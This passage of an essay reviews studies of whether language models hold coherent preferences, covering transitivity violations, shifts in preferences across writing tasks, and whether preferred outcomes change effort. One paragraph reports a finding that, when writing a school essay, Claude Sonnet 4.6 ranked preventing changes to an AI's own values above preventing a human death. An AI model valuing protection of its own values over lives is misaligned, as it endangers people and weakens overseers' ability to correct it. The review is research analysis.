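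They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the shortfall with what one ordering with equal noise would produce by chance. The excess was statistically significant for every model and task, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. It was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9.2 points for OLMo on the car dilemmas.

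Chawla and colleagues say that no random utility model, including Thurstone's, could explain these results. That claim is too strong, because Thurstone's model violates the strong form of transitivity whenever the noise varies enough between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate standard deviation for each outcome, so the test doesn't rule out the kind of ordering they fitted.

In one example from the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These majority choices form a cycle, so no single ordering can explain them, however noisy the choices are, but one example doesn't show how common such cycles are.

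Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings by fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Under this mixture, the language model in effect picks one of the orderings at random for each question and chooses by it, except that some answers are pure coin flips. The fit gave substantial weight to more than one ordering in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but four of those 19 fits had not settled on reliable estimates.

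Human answers to the car dilemmas were also mixed. One ordering, which mostly protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 per cent of the answers, and another, which protected doctors and executives, accounted for 26 per cent. Gemma 4 had a single ordering that resembled the first.

In Chawla and colleagues' tests, the mixture usually predicted choices in held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering did. But a Bradley–Terry model assumes equal noise for every item, so the comparison does not show whether a mixture would also predict better than one ordering with a separate noise level for each item.

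For example, in a test on the populations of fifty American cities, two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers placed Denver third, while the main one placed it forty-first. Those two orderings together had 41 per cent of the weight. Triples that included Denver violated the strong form more than twice as often as the average triple. It seems more natural to say that the model has one ranking and is very unsure about Denver than that it has several rankings. The inconsistency comes from the model's beliefs, as it did with the diner who ordered steak, so it is not evidence about what the model prefers.

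Multiple orderings do not explain every violation either. The fit found only one ordering behind OLMo's answers about half-lives, even though their excess shortfall, 7.7 points, was one of the largest. Gemma 4's answers to the car dilemmas also violated the strong form despite having a single ordering.

### The same choice in different tasks

When a language model chooses between two outcomes, the choice is usually part of a larger task, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made its choices once with no task and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. It could reason briefly before answering. The experiments covered more than 1.2 million choices.

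In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in six tasks, such as judging which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 comparisons between two tasks (37 per cent) showed a significant difference. Significant differences were much less common when Trhlik and colleagues only reworded the questions (10 per cent of comparisons) or changed how randomly the model picked its words (5 per cent).

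The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the model itself. The overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but many outcomes swapped places with others ranked near them.

| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between some two tasks | Shift in the exchange rate for the median pair of outcomes |
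|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

The exchange rate in the last column is the ratio of two outcomes' fitted utilities, measured from a zero point at which nothing changes. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate among the five conditions by the lowest. The median shift, averaged over the five models, was a factor of 2.47. Between two typical conditions, it was a factor of 1.55.

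These ratios are weaker evidence on whether a model has a single ordering than the changes in rank are. If averting a death has a utility of 2 in two tasks, and a sum of money has a utility of 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other, the ratio rises from 4 to 10 while the ranking stays the same. Ratios also become very large when the smaller utility is close to zero, which may explain why a few shifted more than a hundredfold. Nor can a ratio of utilities be read as a number of lives, because Mazeika and colleagues found that utility grew with the logarithm of the quantity, so twice the utility takes far more than twice as many lives.

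Changes in rank are harder to explain away. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. No single ordering of those outcomes fits all these choices.

One could keep a single ordering by treating the same outcome as a different option when it is chosen for an essay than when it is chosen for a video. Broome's principle would allow this if the model is choosing what to write, because a sentence that suits one audience may not suit another. If the model is judging which event would be better, the kind of document seems irrelevant, because a death is equally bad whether the model is writing an essay or a video. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's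 preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within the batch, because it isn't clear that an agent's answers should agree across roles. A model could pass every such test and still have a different ordering for each role.

### Whether preferred outcomes affect effort

If a model has preferences in the sense most philosophers use, those preferences should help explain what it does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

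The researchers first fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's choices between political policies and between saving lives that differed in religion, nationality or species. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and the models' choices also passed checks of transitivity. By the usual measures, each model had a clear ordering within each group of outcomes.

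The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, the work was for a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

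| What the prompts compared | How often the judges favoured the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent. A lack of room to improve can't explain this, since a plain instruction to try harder improved the models' work in most cases. The sponsor's offer also had some effect, since the models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and did not use the fitted rankings to choose them.

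Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to choice questions are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model in other settings. A defender of the fitted utilities could reply that a model may not believe the sponsor is real, or may have learned to write equally well whatever the reward. People with strong preferences between charities might also write about the same essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. So the fitted rankings may govern what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

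These experiments all rely on answers given separately. Buchanan and Foster, for example, started a new session for every question, so the model had no record of its earlier choices. An agent that acts over many steps usually has such a record, which it could use to avoid a loss, as Thornley's rule requires, or to stick to a plan. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who observed that money pumps can exploit intransitive answers from language models. But isolated answers can't show whether a model would still pay if it had a record of its trades and had been told which offers were coming. To find out, an experimenter could describe the dean's three offers to a model with cyclic preferences, then make them one at a time and see whether the model pays $20 to keep the contract it already has.
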